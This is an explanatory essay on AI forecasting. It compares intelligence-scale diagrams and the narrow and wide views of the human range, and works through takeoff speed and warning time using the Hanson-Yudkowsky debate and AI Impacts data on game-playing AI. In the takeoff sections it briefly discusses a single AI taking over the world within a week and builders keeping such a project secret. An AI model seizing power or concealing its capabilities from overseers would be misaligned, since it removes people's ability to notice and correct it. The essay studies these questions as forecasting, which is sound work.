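# How long between chimpanzee-level AI and vastly superhuman AI: rival pictures of the intelligence scale and the warning time each implies

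## The diagrams, and how a drawing becomes a forecast of warning time

An intelligence scale is a line on which someone places minds (a mouse, a chimpanzee, a person, a computer program) from less to more intelligent. People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence draw such lines mostly to argue about how much time will pass between AI about as capable as an animal and AI far beyond any human. If it takes decades, governments and researchers can watch the machines improve and prepare, but they mostly can't if the last and most important part takes a few weeks. Forecasters disagree about where the marks on the line belong, and some deny that one line can hold all minds.

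Superintelligence, at the far end of the line, is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea predates the diagrams. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Forecasters call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". They describe it as fast or slow, but nobody can test those descriptions without a date or a rate. Chimpanzee-level AI, at the other end of the interval, is AI whose general ability matches a chimpanzee's, though there is no agreed test for that.

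The human range lies between the two and runs from the least to the most capable ordinary humans. The labels for its ends, "village idiot" and "Einstein", come from the original diagrams and are still used. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual reason for caring about the width of this range, which is that it determines how long people have between AI that matters to the economy and AI that could threaten human existence.

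### Three ways to draw the line

The diagrams appear in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. He begins with the intelligence scale as people know it from everyday life, a line with only two marks, the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky calls this view parochial because humans deal socially only with other humans, so the variety they meet feels like all the variety there is.

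His own line has marks for a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein crowded toward the left, and nothing to the right of them. He puts the two humans almost on top of each other because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". He writes that the "brain-design-distance" between the idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. He imagines the empty stretch holding things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. He got most of these from science fiction, and he concedes in the same essay that reasoning from novels is a fallacy.

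The remaining diagram is one he attributes to other people. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run future, had noticed that some academics who wrote about enhanced humans seemed to have an evenly spaced line in mind. It goes from mouse to chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and finally Einstein, with about the same gap each time. (The order is presumably a joke at the academics' expense, since it puts an enhanced human below Einstein.)

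The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had defended something like this at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He looked at the crowded diagram and told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong, and that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had read about Jupiter Brains, hypothetical computers the size of a planet, when he was twelve.

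That diagnosis is too quick. Yudkowsky's account of the exchange gives no reasons for Hofstadter's view, but readers of Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the essay in 2008, soon suggested some. One guessed that Hofstadter wanted the last solid mark on the line to be the most intelligent thing known to exist, with everything beyond it left as speculation. Another distinguished automatic abilities from deliberate reasoning. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without instruction, can read other people's intentions, and know roughly how objects fall. But in deliberate reasoning, this reader thought, a very good thinker may do more in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime, though he based that figure only on his own impressions. If he was right about the distinction, Hofstadter and Yudkowsky were measuring different things, and reading science fiction would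 not have resolved their disagreement.

Two positions grew out of these drawings. On the narrow-range view, the human range is tiny compared with the distances below and above it. On the wide-range view, the human range is large compared with the distance below it. The two views disagree about the part of the scale below Einstein, but they can agree about the part above him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Yudkowsky's comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, reports the comparison as the claim that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Someone who spreads humans over most of the line between chimpanzee and Einstein can accept that claim.

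### What the axis could measure

None of the three lines has a unit. A reader of the 2008 essay immediately objected that everyone can agree on the order of the marks, but not on whether Einstein is 20% smarter than the reader, three times smarter, or ten times smarter. The order shows which of two minds is smarter but not which of two gaps is larger, and the dispute is entirely about the gaps. Claims that intelligence grows exponentially also require, at a minimum, a way to compare gaps. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical critique of this way of picturing minds, points out that such a curve has intelligence on its vertical axis, so without a linear ordering there is no quantity that could grow.

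People draw the line to represent difference in brain design, performance on tasks, development effort, or calendar time, often without saying which.

Yudkowsky's text is about brain design, which is an imprecise measure of the distance between minds. A sympathetic reader pointed out that a mouse, too, has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If sharing these parts puts the idiot next to Einstein, it puts the mouse there as well, and the whole line from mouse to Einstein shrinks to a dot. To keep the chimpanzee at a distance, Yudkowsky needs a finer measure, such as the number of genetic changes or the time evolution took to accumulate them. His spacing looks secure by that measure. Anna Salamon, later a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, noted in the same discussion that the genetic differences between chimpanzees and humans took immensely longer to evolve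 than those between one human and another.

But Salamon added that a line showing what each mind can accomplish might look quite different, especially if one subtracts accomplishments instead of comparing their logarithms. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two lines would diverge as much as his readers thought. He replied that with a sufficiently biased measure, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, anyone can make the gap between Einstein and the idiot as large as they like. He also wanted to measure whatever it is in a mind that produces accomplishments. If two clones of Einstein had the same education, but one was locked in an asylum while the other did physics, their historical achievements would differ hugely even though they were equally intelligent. This is a good argument against counting historical achievements, but a much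 weaker one against tests that everyone takes under the same conditions.

Tests of that kind do measure performance, but each covers only a small part of what minds can do. *The range of human intelligence*, a page from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, mentions IQ as a broad measure of performance and chess players' Elo ratings as a narrow one, but says that no general measure is meaningful across the space of possible minds. It is also unclear what multiplying intelligence would mean. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. The post leaves open what a mind of ten times the quality would do, because there are several ways to improve quality and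 no obvious way to put a factor on any of them.

A reader of the 2008 essay proposed using Robert Freitas's "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale that covers everything from plants to superintelligences. All humans, from the village idiot to Einstein, score around 13 on it, and the theoretical ceiling is about 50. The scale would settle the matter in favor of the narrow-range view if it measured intelligence, but another reader pointed out that it measures the efficiency of information processing. A Josephson junction, a tiny superconducting switch, scores around 23, higher than any human.

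Development effort is the research, computing power and time needed to build a machine that reaches a given level. AI Impacts most wants to know this quantity, but has no formal unit for it. It proposes only to compare stretches of the scale with one another, such as the human range with the step from mouse to human, or from rock to mouse. A machine can be close to a given level in design and may still need much more effort to reach it. In AI Impacts' extreme example, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's, yet nobody would infer that an engineer who had built the equivalent of the dead one was nearly finished.

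Calendar time differs from effort, because the same effort may take two years or ten, depending on how many researchers and how much computing power go into it. It is the only one of the four that a forecast of warning time can use directly.

An argument that starts from Yudkowsky's drawing and ends with a date has to convert differences in design into effort, and then effort into time. AI Impacts describes the first step as a further claim that such arguments "sometimes" make, that because the idiot and Einstein are close, getting from one to the other must take little effort, and progress near human level will therefore look very fast. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out the whole argument before rejecting it. The argument is that all humans share basically one design and the dullest differ from the sharpest by imperceptible steps, so AI development will probably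 cross the range of human ability "in a blink", without spending years at the level of an employable but limited worker. Whether the post is right to reject this depends on how hard machines are to improve, which the drawing doesn't show. Similar brains might well mean little extra effort, but that is an additional premise that anyone relying on it has to defend.

Even with an agreed unit, the spacing between animals can depend on whether one compares their scores by ratio or by subtraction. The encephalization quotient is an example. It compares an animal's brain with the brain expected in an average mammal of the same body weight, and Serendip Studio explains that a score of 2.0 means twice the expected encephalization. Its table has humans at 7.44, chimpanzees at 2.49 and mice at 0.50. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger and psychiatrist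 Scott Alexander used rounded values of 7.5, 2.5 and 0.5 and found that he didn't know what to do with them. The chimpanzee's score is five times the mouse's and the human's is three times the chimpanzee's, so by ratio the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger. By subtraction, the step from chimpanzee to human is larger, at 5 units against 2. The same scores therefore put the chimpanzee 59% of the way from mouse to human on a logarithmic axis and 29% of the way on a linear one.

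The encephalization quotient is an unreliable measure of animal intelligence. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites a study by Deaner and colleagues in which overall brain size predicted the cognitive ability of non-human primates better than the quotient did. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* likewise describes absolute brain size, or the relative size of the neocortex, as the best predictor in primates. The quotient is also calculated for a whole species, so it can't help place the village idiot relative to Einstein. It serves here only as an example of how one set of numbers can produce two pictures.

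### From distance to dates

The step from any such line to a forecast is the same one a traveller makes with a map. Crossing time, the calendar time AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top, is distance divided by speed. Where the speed changes along the way, one cuts the line into stretches and adds up the times:

T = d₁/v₁ + d₂/v₂ + d₃/v₃ + …

Here each d is the length of a stretch, and each v is the speed at which AI moves through it, in the same unit per year. Redrawing the axis, for instance on a logarithmic scale, changes both the distances and the speeds but leaves T the same. So a picture that shows only the distances is compatible with any date.

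Warning time, unlike crossing time, runs from the moment people could recognise that dangerous AI is coming to the moment it exists. A century of steady progress gives no warning if no one could have recognised any of it as a sign.

To see what a wide human range would look like, Alexander's post uses an invented "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Alexander supposed that a project reaches chimpanzee level five years after it starts. Twenty points in five years is 4 points a year, and at that pace the remaining 180 points to Einstein take 45 years, which he rounds to fifty.

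For comparison, a narrow scale might put the chimpanzee at 40, the village idiot at 98 and Einstein at 100. These numbers are also invented, and the pace is still 4 points a year.

| Scale | Chimpanzee to idiot | Idiot to Einstein | Chimpanzee to Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's wide scale (20, 50, 200) | 7.5 years | 37.5 years | 45 years |
| Illustrative narrow scale (40, 98, 100) | 14.5 years | 6 months | 15 years |

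How each total in the last column divides matters more than the total itself, which depends on where the invented marks were placed. AI spends five-sixths of the time from chimpanzee to Einstein within the human range on the wide scale, but only a thirtieth on the narrow scale, where the rest passes before it reaches the village idiot.

Suppose, for simplicity, that AI becomes dangerous at the Einstein mark. Observers who are alarmed by chimpanzee-level AI have 45 years of warning on the wide scale and 15 on the narrow one. Observers who wait for AI that resembles a person, even a dull one, have 37.5 years on the wide scale and six months on the narrow one. If they then need two years to agree on what they are seeing, they have 35.5 years left on the wide scale, but on the narrow scale they agree eighteen months after the dangerous system starts running. So the narrow-range view, by itself,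 removes nearly all of the warning from human-like AI. It does not remove the warning from animal-like AI, which on these numbers comes 14.5 years earlier. Observers can use that earlier warning only if they can recognize chimpanzee-level AI.

The results in this example depend heavily on the constant pace. Suppose AI still takes 45 years to get from chimpanzee to Einstein on Alexander's scale, but improves by a steady percentage each year (a little over 5%) instead of a steady number of points. Then the idiot-to-Einstein stretch takes about 27 years instead of 37.5, and the chimpanzee-to-idiot stretch takes about 18 years instead of 7.5. A larger change of speed could make the narrow human range slow to cross and the wide one fast. If progress on the narrow scale slowed to a tenth of a point a year at human level, perhaps because AI had run out of human examples to learn from, the two points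 from idiot to Einstein would take 20 years. To cross the wide human range in six months, AI would have to improve by 300 points a year, 75 times the pace in the example. Many forecasters do expect progress to accelerate once AI does much of the research on AI.

The example also stops at Einstein, and vastly superhuman AI is an unknown distance beyond him. At a constant 4 points a year, a machine as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a chimpanzee would arrive 45 years after AI reaches Einstein's level on the wide scale, and 15 years after on the narrow one. Hardly anyone who favors the narrow range expects to wait 15 years, so most of them must also be assuming that progress will speed up, which they have to argue for separately.

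Alexander put dates on the narrow-range view when he restated Yudkowsky's argument. The forecast that Yudkowsky warns against has AI at mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein's level in 2050. Alexander wrote that, for all anyone knows, AI could follow that schedule through 2030, then match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. This example still gives anyone who was already worried in 2030 a decade before AI matches the average person, though people usually remember the single day between the average person and Einstein.

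## The case that the human range is narrow and will be crossed quickly

Alexander's single day is the conclusion of an argument that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others have made in various forms. Its steps are:

1. All human brains have the same parts, and a dull person differs from a brilliant one only by small genetic changes.
2. The difference in design between any human and a chimpanzee is far larger.
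3. So once engineers have built a machine as capable as a dull person, making it brilliant takes little effort compared with what they have already spent.
4. So AI will pass through the human range in a short time.

The claims about brains and genes are based on biology, while the claim about effort is an assumption about engineering. The conclusion about time also holds only if engineers keep working at roughly their old pace.

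### The machinery that everyone shares

People who hold this view can explain why it seems wrong to others. In a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that people underrate most of what a brain does because they can't observe it in themselves. They know what they see, but not how the visual cortex produces it. Comparing themselves with their neighbours doesn't help, because the neighbours have the same circuitry. To see the circuitry vary, he wrote, one has to look at a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and much of the brain's overall layout. A trainer can get one to hold up signs for "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

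Yudkowsky thought the history of AI also supported this conclusion, and his argument is the best reason in the debate for believing the engineering assumption. Programmers had spent years typing facts into computers, most ambitiously in Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand, and in his opinion this had produced no real intelligence. On his account, the programs lacked the circuitry that a village idiot has and a chimpanzee doesn't. If that circuitry is the hard part, then building a machine at the village idiot's level is most of the work, and the knowledge that separates it from a physicist should be comparatively easy to add.

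Hanson didn't accept the chimpanzee as a useful marker. He replied that computers already did many things nobody could train a chimpanzee to do, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be as good a place to start as any. If he is right, a machine could have a physicist's knowledge before it has a dull person's common sense, and it would be hard to say when it had entered the human range.

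The reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay who separated deliberate reasoning from automatic abilities had a different objection. He suggested that the best reasoners have learned skills that their culture took a long time to develop, and that they practise them for hours every day. Learning these skills takes some general ability, but once learned, they make the gap in reasoning much larger than the gap in ability, so two nearly identical brains could perform very differently.

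That is a good objection to inferring performance from brain design, but it doesn't show that a machine would be slow to cross the gap. A machine able to learn such skills might learn them quickly from books, and its makers could copy them to other machines. Yudkowsky's reply to Salamon, that he wanted to measure what produces accomplishments, answers this objection only if the capacity to learn is nearly the same in everyone, which the reader doubted.

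In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom used the similarity of brains in a way that causes trouble for the argument. He showed the audience Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word symbols, next to the physicist Ed Witten, and said their brains are "basically the same thing", except that one is a little larger and perhaps wired slightly differently. Only 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor, which he considered too few for complicated new mechanisms to evolve. He concluded that relatively minor changes had taken us from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental missiles.

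Later in the same talk, he said AI would reach the level of a chimpanzee only after many years of hard work, and that of the village idiot after "even more years of really, really hard work". But if minor differences between brains take engineers little work to cross, the step from chimpanzee to village idiot should be quick too. If that step can take years, the even smaller one from the village idiot to Witten may also take years.

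A defender can reply that only the ratio matters, and that the step from idiot to genius is much smaller than the step from ape to human, however small that was. This is consistent, but the ratio has to be enormous to give the durations people quote. In Alexander's example, AI takes ten years to get from chimpanzee to average person and one day to get from there to Einstein. At a constant pace, the second distance must be about 3,650 times shorter than the first. Dividing Bostrom's 250,000 generations by 3,650 gives about 68 generations. An average person and Einstein may well be that close in evolutionary terms, or closer, since both can come from the same population. But the calculation gives a day only if every generation of evolution corresponds to the same amount of engineering, and nobody in these exchanges shows that it does.

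### Whether the dull machine is easy to improve

In December 2008, Hanson asked Yudkowsky why improvement should stay easy once a machine reaches human level. Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence was not privileged and had many visible flaws. He wrote that scientists spend very little time thinking about key insights compared with the time they spend chasing red herrings, clinging to silly ideas or going to the bathroom. He guessed that removing this waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold.

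Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a weaker objection to the engineering assumption than it sounds, because the assumption applies only after somebody has built the AI. But the builders may have succeeded by trial and error and not know which part to change next.

In a 2010 post in the same book, Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to yield a design vastly better than New York, because cities work by getting many interdependent details right. He expected minds to be similar and to improve best through gradual changes. The comparison also suggests an objection to the argument from similar brains, since two cities can both have streets, sewers and a port, yet the poorer one may still need decades to catch up.

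Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sets out three scenarios, including an "intelligence fizzle" in which the similarity of human brains does not lead to rapid gains beyond them. Engineers could build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but every further gain would require exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial von Neumanns would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Companies would not find them worth the cost, and life would go on mostly as before.

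Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but nothing in the biology rules it out. He focuses the paper instead on how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Those gains determine the speed of takeoff, so his case for a fast one doesn't depend on a narrow human range.

One variant of the argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a discussion post, observes that Einstein's brain didn't need three times the training of an ordinary physics professor's. A slight difference in his brain apparently let him do far more than other very good physicists. The post concludes that AI may make a similar leap near that level, from a small change in design or perhaps in computing power. This combines Hofstadter's belief that Einstein belongs far to the right on the intelligence scale with Yudkowsky's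 belief that his brain was nearly the same as everyone else's. It implies that AI would pass quickly through the top of the human range, regardless of its pace lower down.

Commenters found two problems with it. The first is that evolution selected only weakly for skill at abstract physics, so a small change in a human brain might release a lot of unused ability. But developers already train AI for abstract work, and may have used up the equivalent gains. The second, more damaging problem is that Einstein was competing for discoveries. Someone slightly more insightful than all his rivals reaches the undiscovered physics before them. His record then looks enormously better than theirs, but that gap is almost no evidence of how far apart they are in ability.

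### From "a few moments" to a few years

The diagram supports the modest claim that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's and the strong claim that AI will cross the human range in days or months. People often cite the same texts for both.

*My Childhood Role Model* makes only the modest claim and does not forecast how long AI will take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that there is room above Einstein because human brains are badly suited to science. He writes that people evolved to chase deer and argue over the meat, and that they need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, but nobody comes close to that number.

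Bostrom's talk adds an argument from physics. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres per second at most, but can travel at the speed of light in computers. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. These figures describe components, so we can't infer from them how fast a machine would think, but they make it hard to believe that Einstein is near the upper limit of intelligence.

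Bostrom makes the strong claim in the same talk. He says that after years of work to reach the level of the village idiot, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten". He compares AI to a train that doesn't stop at "Humanville Station" and is likely "to swoosh right by". He says only that this picture is "probably" true, but he gives no reason for such a fast crossing other than the layout of the line. Tim Urban's illustrated essays on the blog Wait But Why brought similar drawings to a large readership in 2015.

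Bostrom is more careful in *Superintelligence*. He still writes that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" on a less parochial view (quoted on organism.earth), but he considers three scenarios for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, part of the online reading group on the book, summarizes them. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. One participant in the group's discussion found the case for the faster scenarios weak. AI might suddenly exploit spare computing power or a large store of existing content, but the participant thought these were one-off gains that had probably been used up already. The only remaining argument, in this participant's view, was that people, and later the AI itself, would put vastly more effort into the project.

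The durations Yudkowsky gave in his debate with Hanson depended on what he was timing. On 1 December 2008 he wrote that "fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end of that time, in his view, the AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly deliver technology that humans would need decades to develop. On 10 December Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's position as a single AI growing, within roughly a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson guessed that this meant sixty doublings of capability, or about one every three hours.

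Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected it to take "some number of years" to push the AI up to a critical point, after which it would improve much faster. They disagreed partly because they were using different scales. Hanson was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output, and billions of people together have a great deal of it. An AI could become smarter than Einstein long before it matched the world on Hanson's scale.

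On 11 December Yudkowsky added that his core argument didn't depend on the rise taking only a week, and that two years would do. He counted time in computer operations. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps one after another in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He called this whole range "a narrow window". In *Hard Takeoff*, another of his posts from that month, he had argued that growth would stay slow enough for people to follow only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law. A commenter on that post objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that the rise might take an hour or a day but not six months. The objection seems right, because if the whole range from a week to a century is narrow, the argument gives no reason to prefer the short end of it.

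| Text | Stretch of the scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| *My Childhood Role Model* | Village idiot to Einstein | None given |
| Yudkowsky, 1 December 2008 | Rapid rise to far above anything else | Weeks or hours |
| Yudkowsky, 10 December 2008 | Up to the critical point | Some number of years |
| Yudkowsky, 11 December 2008 | Rapid rise after the critical point | Two years would be short enough |
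| Bostrom's talk | Village idiot to beyond Witten | "A few moments" |
| Bostrom's book, fast scenario | Human level to superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Slate Star Codex | Average person to Einstein | One day, "for all we know" |

Only Bostrom's talk and Alexander's example say how long AI would take to cross the human range. Yudkowsky's estimate of weeks or hours starts when an AI can strongly improve itself. He thought AI would reach that point by the time it was slightly superhuman and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably considerably earlier. The point could therefore fall below the village idiot, above Einstein or somewhere between, and in the years before it AI might move slowly through much of the human range. If AI spends several years at human levels of ability, Bostrom's "few moments" are wrong, but Yudkowsky's position in the debate may still hold.

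These differences affect how much warning people would get. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* took "hard takeoff" to mean a rise without warning, and pointed out that people might have years or decades of notice if the rise had to wait for a machine able to rewrite an AI textbook. Hanson similarly argued that in the two-year version, if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. So even on his account, a long enough rise could give a warning if the builders failed to hide it.

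Later summaries also give a wide range of durations. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Yudkowsky's view at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring, but not decades. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the typical scenario of "a decade or two ago" as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months.

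### What would count for and against the view

The modest claim is easier to test. A machine far better than the best humans at most intellectual work would confirm it. If AI levelled off near the best humans in field after field while developers kept increasing their effort, that would count against the claim.

The best evidence for the strong claim would be a general system that does most of what a dull person can do and then overtakes the best people within months, without a huge increase in spending. If its developers spent a hundred times more in those months, the extra money might explain the quick crossing. A general system that stayed above the average person and below the best for years, while research and computing power grew, would count heavily against the claim.

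Single tasks are harder to interpret. Before he doubted the argument, Alexander thought Go supported it. He recounts in Slate Star Codex that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and that one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Those six months cover only the last part of the human range. In 1997 the best program had only managed to beat an eleven-year-old who gave it an eleven-stone head start, and progressing from there to beating Lee Sedol took nearly twenty years.

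Alexander changed his mind because Katja Grace found that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Defenders of the narrow range can answer that a chess program has none of the general circuitry people share, so its progress is weak evidence about a machine that has it. But if they dismiss chess for this reason, they have to dismiss Go as well. They should also say beforehand what would qualify a machine as a village idiot. Otherwise, whenever a machine spends years within the human range, they can say it wasn't general enough to count.

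## The case that the human range is wide, and the record of games and single tasks

Even if the chess record is set aside, defenders of the narrow range still have to show that a small difference between brains means little extra work for engineers. In January 2015, Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepted that all human brains are very similar but denied that this shows how hard it is to turn a dull machine into a brilliant one. She and her colleagues also looked for direct evidence of how wide the human range is, by examining how much people's performance differs and how long machines had taken to get from the bottom of the range to the top.

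### The rocket car with a broken fuel tank

Writing for AI Impacts, Grace described a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. The owner is building another car, which is still slower than any in the yard. He reasons that once it reaches two miles per hour, it will soon match the fastest, because the slow cars are so similar to the fast ones.

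But a slow car in the yard may be a fast one with a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. The first car ever built that can go faster than two miles per hour contains very little of that work, and Grace suggests that its makers might need another two centuries to build a fast one. Similarly, a dull person may be a damaged copy of a design that works brilliantly in other people, while a dull machine may be the best its makers know how to build.

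Grace thought harmful mutations could cause the differences in intelligence between people. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each child has one new harmful mutation on average, and that each such mutation cuts a person's expected number of children by 1%. Mutations then accumulate until selection removes them as fast as they appear, which happens at about 1/0.01 = 100 per person. By chance some people will carry 80 and others 120, and if the mutations affect the brain, these people will differ in intelligence. The calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so engineers can't infer that difficulty from the differences between people. Grace allowed that engineers could learn something from human variation if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the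 difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

This removes a reason to expect a quick crossing but gives no reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its summary of the subject, and concludes that human variation is very weak evidence about the pace of AI until someone knows where the variation comes from. If people were instead getting smarter through recent improvements to the brain's architecture, such improvements would seem fairly easy to find. If people became much smarter just by spending more energy on thinking, bigger machines would probably be much smarter too.

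The rocket car analogy also fits some kinds of engineering better than others. A neural network, a program that learns from examples or practice, plays games like a beginner early in its training and may play like a champion by the end, with no change in design. Partway through training, it is like a fast car that lacks fuel. But its makers first had to find the design, and only the history of particular tasks shows how long that takes.

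### How far apart people's results are

To judge how wide the human range is, which Grace's argument doesn't address, AI Impacts first looked at what people produce. In a 1957 study, William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Nearly all of these people were already above average, or they wouldn't have been in the laboratory or the contest.

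Some people can barely do a given task at all. AI Impacts had the impression that for most tasks, people are spread across the whole range from total incapacity to world-champion skill. It also compared minds with bodies, noting that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

These comparisons show that similar designs can perform very differently, but they are poor measures of intelligence. Output can exaggerate differences in ability because it depends on several abilities multiplied together. A researcher who is 1.8 times as good as a colleague at each of finding problems, solving them, writing up the results and getting them published will produce about ten times as much (1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5). A score of zero on the Putnam shows only that the questions were too hard for that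 person, who may be much closer to the winner than to someone who can't add. AI Impacts concedes that it can't separate general ability from learning or from non-cognitive skills.

### How long machines took to cross the range

Machines offer a more direct test, because their makers have to bring them from the bottom of the human range to the top by design or training. AI Impacts (2020) published how long machines took to cross that range in five tasks, having already published a time for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The table also shows how long machines spent below the human range before entering it.

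| Task and measure | Entered the human range | Reached the top | Years inside | Years below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, by rating | 1957: a program at about 800, a beginner's rating | 2006: Rybka at 2902, above the best human rating | 49 | About 0 |
| Go, by rank and then by matches | Before 1987: better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 | Under 19 |
| English draughts, by play against humans | About 1956, by 1961 at the latest | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the champion | 33 to 38 | 4 to 10 |
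| StarCraft, by play against humans | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 | About 0 |
| ImageNet, by share of pictures labelled correctly | 2012: AlexNet beats untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 | Over 14 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, by accuracy of diagnosis | 1996: just below eye specialists | 2016: level with specialists | 10 or 20 | Not given |

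The chess entry has the best measure, because players' Elo ratings predict their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many points as the opponent. But the entry's starting date, 1957, is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes it from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems not to have given a source. Internet Chess Club (2025) says that programs could beat human beginners by 1967. The end date, 2006, is also debatable. Most people would choose 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but AI Impacts rejects that date because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Using 1967 and 1997 gives 30 years instead of 49, which is still a long time.

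If AI Impacts' figures are right, chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best one was rated 3558. Chess programs therefore passed through the human range without stopping, as Bostrom said AI would pass through "Humanville Station", but they took decades to do so and their rate of improvement hardly changed.

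AI Impacts' older estimates, which Alexander read in 2017, are lower for two of these games. It gave roughly forty years for chess because it timed the rise from 1300 to 2800 points, which left out the weakest players. It gave about 25 years for Go, using a graph that Grace published in 2013, before AlphaGo existed. By then, programs had covered most of the human range but not the top.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) moved the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. That match alone didn't prove AlphaGo was stronger, but in October 2017 a new version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half of its games against him. The start of the crossing is less certain, because early Go programs didn't play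 in tournaments and their ranks are informed guesses.

For the other two games, the evidence for when AI entered and left the human range is weak. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), part of the evidence that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level is a story that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it. The end date rests on six draws with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. For StarCraft, a fast computer game in which players build armies, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start date on private conversations. The professional who lost to AlphaStar had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit, so the crossing may not have been complete. AlphaStar also played the sequel to the game that the 1998 programs played. These problems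 would not turn decades into months, but they make the numbers too rough for fine comparisons.

ImageNet is the only entry where AI seems to have crossed the human range quickly. It is a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, and in the version of the task AI Impacts used, a person or program gets five guesses per picture. Five untrained people tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), and their median score was 81%. AlexNet scored 84.7% in 2012. Three years later another program scored 95.5%, slightly better than the 94.9% of the best trained person for whom AI Impacts had a figure.

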